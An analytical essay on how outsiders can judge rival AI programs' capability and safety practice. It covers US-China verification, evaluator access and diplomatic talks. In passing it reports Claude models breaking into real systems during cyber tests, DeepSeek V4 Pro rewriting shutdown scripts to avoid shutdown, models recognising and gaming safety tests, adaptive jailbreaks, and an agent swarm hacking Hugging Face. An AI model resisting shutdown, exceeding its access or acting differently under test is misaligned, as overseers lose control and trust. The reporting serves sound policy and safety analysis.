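A government that wanted to hide a large data center would also have to hide its construction, power supply, chip deliveries and maintenance. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) studies an extreme case, a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Once it was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat, and listening devices would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to pick it up.

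The site would be much easier to notice during construction. It would need dozens of large pressure vessels, which few shipyards can make, and heavy power cables, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Repairs could also reveal it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted training about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government could in principle build such a site, but would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

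Secrecy can also lead people to suspect a data center where there is no sign of one. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, writing in a personal capacity, considers a military complex being built in southwest Beijing. It covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that it has enough space for an enormous data center, a lake that could cool it, and a military purpose that would explain the tight security.

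Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that a Chinese government with a secret AGI program would try to hide the evidence. As with the supposed mobile factories in Iraq, failing to find evidence does not make the program more likely. The size, guards and digging would also fit a protected command center, which Webster thinks the complex probably is. Webster has shown only that the site could hold a data center. New high-voltage lines, cooling equipment or a trail of chip deliveries would be better evidence that it does.

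### How this differs from counting missiles

Proving that nothing is hidden is as hard as it was with the Corona satellites, but in some ways data centers are easier to find than missile bases were. They need a lot of electricity, companies often announce them, and anyone can buy satellite images of them.

Analysts can also forecast the near future fairly well, as they could with Soviet silos whose construction had already begun. Horinger's buildings have taken about two years on average from the first work on the shell to full operation. In August 2026 only one new building was under construction there, and Epoch AI used this to project 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. An unconfirmed report suggests the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but the images can't show whether Huawei will build them.

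A finished data center is harder to interpret than a finished missile silo. Test flights show roughly what a silo's missile can do, but Horinger's chips could be training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to frontier AI. Moving fans show that the computers are producing heat, but not what they are working on. Even in the United States, where companies disclose more, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers only five companies in its estimates of how much computing power individual developers use.

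Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents can also mislead. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, with low computing speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. For running finished models, though, an H20 may be better than an H100. The measure may overstate Chinese-made chips, since outsiders do not know how often they reach their advertised speed in practice.

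Satellite images don't show which algorithms a developer uses. If its researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, they in effect double the capacity of every site they use, with no change visible from above. They can also improve a model without a large new training run, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. There is also no outward sign that a breakthrough is near, and the researchers themselves may not know. Even a correct count of every AI chip in China in December 2024 would not have revealed that DeepSeek was about to release R1.

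## Judging a rival's safety practice from outside, 2024 to 2026

Foreign analysts can roughly estimate the size of Huawei's data center at Horinger and how far DeepSeek's models trail American ones, but they know much less about what DeepSeek's staff do when a model misbehaves during training. Satellite images don't show how cautious a developer is, and its public statements may not either, since a careless company can also say it takes safety seriously.

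The best evidence about a company's safety practice is inside the company, and even its own staff may have trouble finding it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a fourth incident, which staff found only after gathering transcripts for METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In August the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters, according to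 ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A company that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose. An outsider who sees no reported incidents therefore can't tell whether a company is careful or has not looked.

### Rules and promises

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A 2024 standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and leaks of personal data. In sample tests, a model has to give acceptable answers at least 90 percent of the time and refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. A filing is therefore some evidence that a product avoids forbidden answers, but little evidence of the laboratory's wider safety practice, because the 2023 rules exempt models that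 a company does not offer to the public in China.

Chinese regulators have begun to look beyond content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they started work on a national safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that by September the AI regulator had warned about loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, and that a standards committee had issued the third version of its AI safety framework. These documents are evidence of what officials worry about, but they don't establish whether companies have changed their internal procedures in response.

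The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, also tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments. Participation is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can stay away.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those that Western companies had made in Seoul that May. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes a researcher who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries. Because the promises are similar, they are a poor way to tell the companies apart. Signing also required little, since a company could sign without writing down what it would do if a model became dangerous. As of June 2026, DeepSeek,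 Z.ai and Alibaba had not published a framework that set this out, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Papers, ratings and missing test results

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month in the six months before May 2024. Concordia AI counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Single months can be unusual, but a near quadrupling in two years is hard to explain by chance. Most of the research groups are at universities, however, so the counts measure scientists' interest more than companies' safety practices.

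The companies publish much less about their own models. The research company SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6 percent), and only nine models had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine companies cannot have built 857 frontier models, so many of these releases were probably small or specialized and needed little testing. The companies may also have tested models without publishing the results.

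As with the fruitless searches in Iraq, how much this silence matters depends on what an outsider should expect to see. Here, that means how often a careful company would publish. If half of all developers test carefully and careless ones never publish results, a silent developer has about a 9 percent chance of being careful when careful ones publish 90 percent of the time, but about a 47 percent chance when they publish only 10 percent of the time. Americans are used to companies that issue long safety reports with their main models, so they may expect a careful company to publish. Chinese companies submit their assessments to a regulator, which does not publish them, so their silence is weaker evidence of carelessness.

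The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. One of the seven, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. These are the grades for the three Chinese companies and three of the American ones:

| | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
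|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | B− | D− | F | C− | C− | D− |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D− | F | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C− | D | D− | D− | F |
| Control of future powerful AI | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Overall | C+ | D+ | F | D− | D− | F |

The Chinese companies got their best grades on current harms, which the experts judged largely from tests that outsiders can run and from reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI in that category. The Chinese companies did much worse on risk assessment, where the experts relied mainly on what companies disclose about their own testing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek and Alibaba made this harder by not answering its survey, as did xAI and the French company Mistral. The low grades are good evidence that Chinese companies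 disclose little, but weak evidence of how carefully they work.

### What tests of released models measure

DeepSeek recently allowed a closer look by paying Concordia AI to test the August version of V4 Pro. They agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no power to change or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model much safer than the version DeepSeek had released in April. However, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers kept adapting their attacks to get around its refusals. Guardrails, which are extra filters that a company can run around a model, raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

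These scores mostly measure whether a model refuses to help someone who wants to do harm. Keeping control of a powerful system inside the laboratory is a different problem, because the danger comes from the model's own actions and can arise before the company has any customers. A company could train a model to refuse every question about explosives and still give it unsupervised access to the computers that train its successor.

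Concordia AI also ran tests relevant to control. Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. The model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. In May, Concordia AI had reported that protection against misuse was improving across the leading models it monitored, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

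The shutdown result is uncertain because the model often recognized that it was in a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tester, Neo Research, found the ability in models such as Kimi K2.6 and V4 Pro. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere. The House Homeland Security Committee makes a similar point about ordinary evaluations of Chinese models.

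Even a perfect test of a model would not reveal most of what a laboratory does to control it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company monitors its staff's use of models, isolates models during training, protects their weights and reviews a new model before employees can use it. An outsider cannot detect any of these precautions by examining the finished model. A foreign analyst with DeepSeek's weights could test them for a year and still not know whether anyone at the company had the power to stop a training run.

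### Do Chinese companies cut corners?

Many Americans assume that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. They can point to competitive pressure, because Chinese companies are behind and short of chips, and chips used for safety tests are unavailable for training. Weak teams also take more risks in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The published record supports the presumption too. Chinese companies release few test results, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized all three for leaving the danger of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". That guidance may not require much. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most coding models it tested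 had insufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. If companies do only what the state asks, and the state has concentrated on chatbot output, perhaps nobody is paying much attention to the risk of losing control of AI inside the laboratories.

State secrecy could also hide any corner-cutting. China Media Project argues that the Communist Party sees AI as a source of national strength, and that this view seriously constrains companies and scientists. Outsiders know about some American failings because employees have complained publicly or families have sued. None of the three Chinese companies has published a whistleblowing policy, so the lack of similar complaints from their staff is not very reassuring.

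But much of this evidence also counts against Western companies. DeepSeek's failing grade was higher than Mistral's and not far below xAI's. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that frontier laboratories in general do not report results for most safety benchmarks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its staff were already using the model before some outside testing had finished.

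Competitive pressure has also weakened American companies' safety pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company with such a condition may take less care because it believes its rivals are careless, even if that belief is wrong. This can lead to racing even if no one overestimates the rival's capabilities.

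A developer that is behind may also need fewer precautions. Concordia AI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro less dangerous than the leading models in all five areas it tested, so weak internal controls at DeepSeek would matter less than at a company with a stronger model. This argument gets weaker as Chinese models improve, and it is already weak for cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is close to the frontier.

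Chinese companies also have reasons to be careful. The Communist Party has an interest in controlling powerful systems on its own territory, and customers don't want software agents that ignore instructions. In autumn 2026, ByteDance set up a safety department and Moonshot curbed its models' offensive cyber abilities, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. Z.ai had already delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Most of these steps concern what customers can do with a model, so they are better evidence of how the companies prevent misuse than of how they keep control of their models.

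The evidence supports a limited version of the presumption. Chinese companies disclose less than the leading American ones, and DeepSeek's model, at least, is still fairly easy to jailbreak. But no public evidence establishes that Chinese companies are more reckless inside their laboratories than American companies of similar ability.

### How the Chinese see American laboratories

Chinese officials distrust American laboratories too, though they publicly criticize the laboratories' motives more than any skipped tests. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown, the Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). In this view, Americans who warn about dangerous AI are trying to hold China back. Beijing could then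 see an American laboratory's evidence of its own caution as part of that effort.

Some Chinese experts criticize American practice more directly. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued in Paris in February 2025 that the large American companies' lack of transparency made people nervous and that open-source models made problems easier to find. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that outsiders could spot safety problems more easily in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. The distrust is mutual, since Americans complain that Chinese companies publish too few tests. These statements don't establish that Chinese officials think American laboratories test less than Chinese ones, though the officials' private assessments may be harsher.

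### What evaluators found with Anthropic's help

METR's recent work with Anthropic gives some idea of how much anyone can conclude about a laboratory's caution. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the internal version of the company's argument. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

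Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also unsure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Anthropic had withheld examples from the public version that made its monitoring look weaker, so someone who read only that version would have overrated the monitoring.

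This was a fairly light review of one document. In November METR finished a deeper assessment, using extensive non-public data, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Even with greater access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

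Anthropic got the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and was cooperating with its evaluators. An American analyst judging DeepSeek, or a Chinese analyst judging Anthropic, has no internal documents and cannot question staff. An analyst in that position who is confident that the rival is reckless, or that it is careful, is probably relying on something other than the evidence.

### What a believable signal would cost

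To convince its rival that it is careful, a developer has to do something that a careless developer would not find worth copying. A public promise takes almost no effort, so if developers benefit from being thought careful, perhaps because their rivals then slow down, both careful and careless ones will make it. The promise therefore doesn't help a rival tell them apart.

Suppose a developer loses 4 in staff time and exposed secrets by admitting outside evaluators. A careful developer still comes out 6 ahead. A careless one gets the benefit of 10 only if the evaluators fail to catch it. If they would catch it 80 percent of the time, its expected benefit is 2, less than the 4 it would lose, so it will refuse to admit them. If they would catch it only 30 percent of the time, its expected benefit is 7 and it will admit them too, so admitting evaluators is weak evidence that a developer is careful.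 If *q* is the chance of being caught, the loss has to be more than 10(1 − *q*) to deter a careless developer and less than 10 to be worthwhile for a careful one. Weak inspections are therefore convincing only if the loss is large, which at a 30 percent chance of being caught means more than 7.

The clearest real example is Anthropic's arrangement with METR. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic risks embarrassment and leaks, and a developer with something to hide would risk more.

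Critics doubt that Anthropic gives up enough to make the signal convincing. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few people, that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR itself disclosed the social ties. If these ties make its staff less likely to find or report a problem, they lower *q*, and Anthropic would have to give up more for the arrangement to be equally convincing.

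DeepSeek's decision to commission Concordia AI is a weaker signal. The company gave up control over unflattering findings, but the testers only sent questions to the model, which they could have done with the published weights. A careless laboratory with a reasonably well-behaved model could have agreed to the same test.

The public version of the November assessment lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Chinese officials would therefore have to take METR's word for what the evidence contained, and they have less reason than Americans to trust an American evaluator. Showing them the evidence might be more convincing but could also help Chinese companies catch up.

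## Talks, worst-case arguments and the pace of AI development, 2025 to 2026

At the end of February 2025, less than six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States unless a trip was urgent. Officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that American authorities might detain them. People who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and say afterward whom they had met, so the Chinese government probably learned something from the trips too.

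American companies were also restricting access to their models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half owned by Chinese firms, including those based outside China. In April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview but let only a limited group use it.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In May 2026 Trump visited Xi in Beijing, and the two governments agreed to hold new official talks on AI safety, two years after their single meeting in Geneva. Mythos seems to have helped bring about the agreement. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Beijing at first treated the model's reported abilities as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Chinese officials then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools, deny them to China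 and leave Chinese networks and infrastructure exposed.

Chinese officials had little first-hand knowledge of Mythos and initially guessed that it was weaker than Anthropic claimed. This counts against the idea that having little evidence makes a state overestimate its rival, although the officials may have been more alarmed in private. Once they took the model seriously, they had a reason to discuss cyberattacks and crisis communication with Washington. But Lee also expected Beijing to speed up its work on AI agents, which it saw as a chance to leap ahead.

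On 20 September Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Global Times, the two delegations held their first AI dialogue during this eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

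Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. They agreed to hold a regular AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

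Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

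The scope of that agreement is unclear. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would cover far less. The Chinese account mentions neither a military agreement nor a session of the AI Dialogue due that month. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

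The governments had much wider contact at the end of 2026 than at the start of 2025. The announced agreements provide for talks and warnings, but they do not give either country access to the other's laboratories or unreleased models.

### What talks could reveal

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued at an Asia Society event in July that talks are worth holding even if they settle nothing. Talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going", Chu said, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chu wanted to learn about China's successes and failures, and warned that a country that shuts itself out loses the ability to understand its rival's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

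Chinese officials can read that argument too, and they will say less if they think American delegates have come to look for weaknesses to exploit. The delegates also need to know what to ask. American weapons scientists learned how China kept its warheads safe by talking to their Chinese counterparts, whereas the AI talks grew out of a trade negotiation. In Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani points out that the alert plan leaves out companies. A finance official can explain what a government fears, but probably doesn't know which training runs failed. Unless engineers and evaluators join the dialogue, it will reveal much less than Chu hopes.

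Critics of talks can answer that a rival will use them to deceive. An AI delegation could describe new safety rules and leave out a large training run, much as China's weapons scientists left out their new warheads in 1994. Such an omission is easier to catch when the listener can check the delegation's account against satellite images, chip sales and released models. Talks are therefore most trustworthy while those sources are still available, and are a poor replacement for them once they are lost.

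Leaks are a greater concern for the country that is ahead. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American evaluators explained how they search for a dangerous ability, they might reveal that American models already have it, or show which problems their tests miss. But some leaks would be welcome. If a Chinese company learned how to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers, Americans would be safer too.

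The Chinese travel advice shows that Beijing also worries about leaks. If contact only moved secrets between the two countries, at most one government could be right to fear a net loss. They can both gain if some of what they exchange helps prevent accidents.

The incident channel may be easier to justify than the wider talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires only that both countries admit they share vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other. Officials could use it to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Until the two countries settle this, a month without a warning is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. Earlier direct lines have not always worked. In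 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

### What arguments about pace assume about China

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request would be the same whether China is two months behind or nine, but it assumes that China might take part and that other countries could tell whether it was keeping its word. A government that had lost sight of Chinese AI would find the second assumption especially hard to defend.

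The proposals of Anthropic's Dario Amodei depend much more on the size of the gap. In his September call for a slowdown, he wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

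If a 90-day wait set American developers back three months and did not slow Chinese developers at all, a seven-month lead, the average on Epoch AI's index since 2023, would shrink to four months after one wait and one month after two. A two-month lead would disappear before the first wait ended. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American developers could do other work during the wait and Chinese companies that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat. Even so, the proposal is much easier to accept if the lead is six to nine months, as Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimates, than if it is two to three months, as Zhang Yaqin estimates. An official who plans for the smallest lead consistent with the evidence would probably reject it.

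In early November Reuters reported that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Taken literally, that condition leaves considerable room for guardrails, because the published estimates all put the United States ahead, and guardrails could delay it by months before it fell behind at all. In September, however, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and by that standard even a shrinking lead could be unacceptable. In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Better intelligence could help the president estimate the size of the lead, but he would still have to judge how much of it to give up.

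Bessent favors speed without assuming that China is strong everywhere. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for the United States (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he thought China's own chip technology was "probably many years behind", but he still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as a defense against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Someone who thinks losing would be terrible will favor building even when they estimate that a rival is weak, and an official who would want full speed at almost any estimate of China has little room to speed up when the estimate rises.

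Chinese statements are mostly about what Americans want, and less about how good American models are. On 16 November a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

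Chinese officials can reach this view without seeing inside OpenAI, because Washington publishes its export controls and announced the latest ones the day Mao spoke. The Chinese commentators described by Asia Times (2026) agreed that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, a rival can respond to American policy by building faster even when it sees that policy clearly. The same commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, so offering talks can also make a rival think its own position is stronger.

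China has not put speed above everything else, though. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell it the H200, a fairly advanced AI chip, the Chinese government held up purchases even though the country's leading AI companies wanted the chips. Officials were debating whether buying them would make China more dependent on the United States.

### Competition at home and investors' money

American companies also race one another, and investors reward them for growth. The best way to separate these pressures from fear of China is to look at times when the two would have led to different decisions.

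After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. Many experts believed at the time that China was years behind, so Google was almost certainly reacting to OpenAI rather than to China.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 comes closer to testing how news about China affects the pace of AI development. Within days Sam Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This fits the objection that a clear view of a close rival can speed up a race. But OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, roughly on the schedule Altman had announced three days before R1 came out. Investors at first took R1 as a sign that companies might need to buy fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent in one day.

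The largest spending plans also predated the shock. More than two weeks before R1's release, Microsoft had announced that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year. Over the rest of 2025, the American lead on Epoch AI's index grew again, and American companies kept increasing their spending. If fear of China had set their pace, they should have slowed down as the lead grew.

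This evidence is far from complete. Executives may invoke China to win over investors and officials, as Altman did in 2017, which makes pressure from China hard to distinguish from pressure at home. Companies' internal schedules would be better evidence, because they would show whether managers moved release dates after Chinese launches or American ones. Still, the public record suggests that domestic competition and the money behind it influence the companies' pace more than competition with China does. Harjani likewise expects an alert system to do little to reduce competition, since companies in both countries will keep seeking an advantage.

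Beliefs about China's AI program probably matter most when the government considers slowing all American companies at once. A company asked to wait alone can object that an American competitor will overtake it. Under Amodei's proposals, the competitor would have to wait too, so China becomes the main competitive argument against waiting. A high estimate of China's program may therefore do more to block a slowdown than to make anyone work faster.

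### If contact ended

The following reasoning is hypothetical, not a forecast. It assumes that the talks end, Chinese companies stop releasing weights and researchers stop traveling between the two countries. The relationship does have weak points. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts worry about the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington.

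American analysts would lose some of their knowledge much faster than the rest:

| American judgment | Main evidence today | After contact ends |
|---|---|---|
| How far Chinese models trail | Tests of released models | Weak within about six months |
| How Chinese companies train models | Technical papers, weights and conversations | Out of date within months |
| How easily people can misuse Chinese models | Outside tests | Reliable only for old models |
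| How Chinese laboratories control their models | Very little | Almost as uncertain as before |
| How many large data centers China has | Satellite images | Survives |
| How many AI chips China can make | Production limits and company accounts | Mostly survives |
| Whether China would try to race to AGI | Policy documents, spending and speeches | Survives in part, but was never firm |

The estimate of the gap would probably cause the most trouble. Suppose that on the day contact ends, analysts think China is four to nine months behind. After that, they can say only that it is advancing at between half and one and a half times the American pace. The range then widens by half a month at each end every month. After six months it is one to twelve months, and after eight it is zero to thirteen. A worst-case planner would now prepare for a China that had caught up, even though the midpoint was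 still six and a half months and nobody had seen any sign of faster Chinese progress.

Analysts could use what they still know to narrow the range. A country with far fewer chips than the United States could advance one and a half times as fast only if it used them much better or relied heavily on computers abroad. American cloud companies' records could help analysts check whether it was renting computers, but no outside evidence could rule out a more efficient training method.

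Analysts would also have to decide why the companies had stopped publishing. Say there is a 5 percent chance that a company has made a major breakthrough. It would close its models 90 percent of the time if it had, and 30 percent of the time otherwise, for commercial or safety reasons. If it closes them, the chance of a breakthrough rises to about 14 percent, enough to cross the 10 percent threshold in the earlier example of when to build. But if Beijing ordered every company to close its models, each would do so whether or not it had a breakthrough. Analysts could then infer nothing about one company's progress from its silence, although they would still have to ask why Beijing gave the order.

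Even then, the United States might be able to assess Chinese models. Chinese companies would still want customers, and foreigners could try to reach closed Chinese models through intermediaries, as Chinese users already do with American ones. Even rough tests through a company's servers could be useful, as they were with Kimi K3. Analysts would lose this evidence only if Beijing also stopped foreigners from using the models, or if the companies kept their best systems for internal use.

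Beijing would lose less insight into American capability, because the leading American models are already closed. But it would lose conversations with American researchers and the promised incident warnings. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting on its own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If something similar hit a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. With so little time to gather evidence, they could adopt worst-case assumptions faster than they would when estimating the capability gap.

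American companies might barely change their schedules, since they would still be competing with one another. Government decisions would be more likely to affect the pace of development. Eight months after contact ended, an official who used the midpoint of the estimate could still approve a 90-day wait, while one who used the low end would refuse it.
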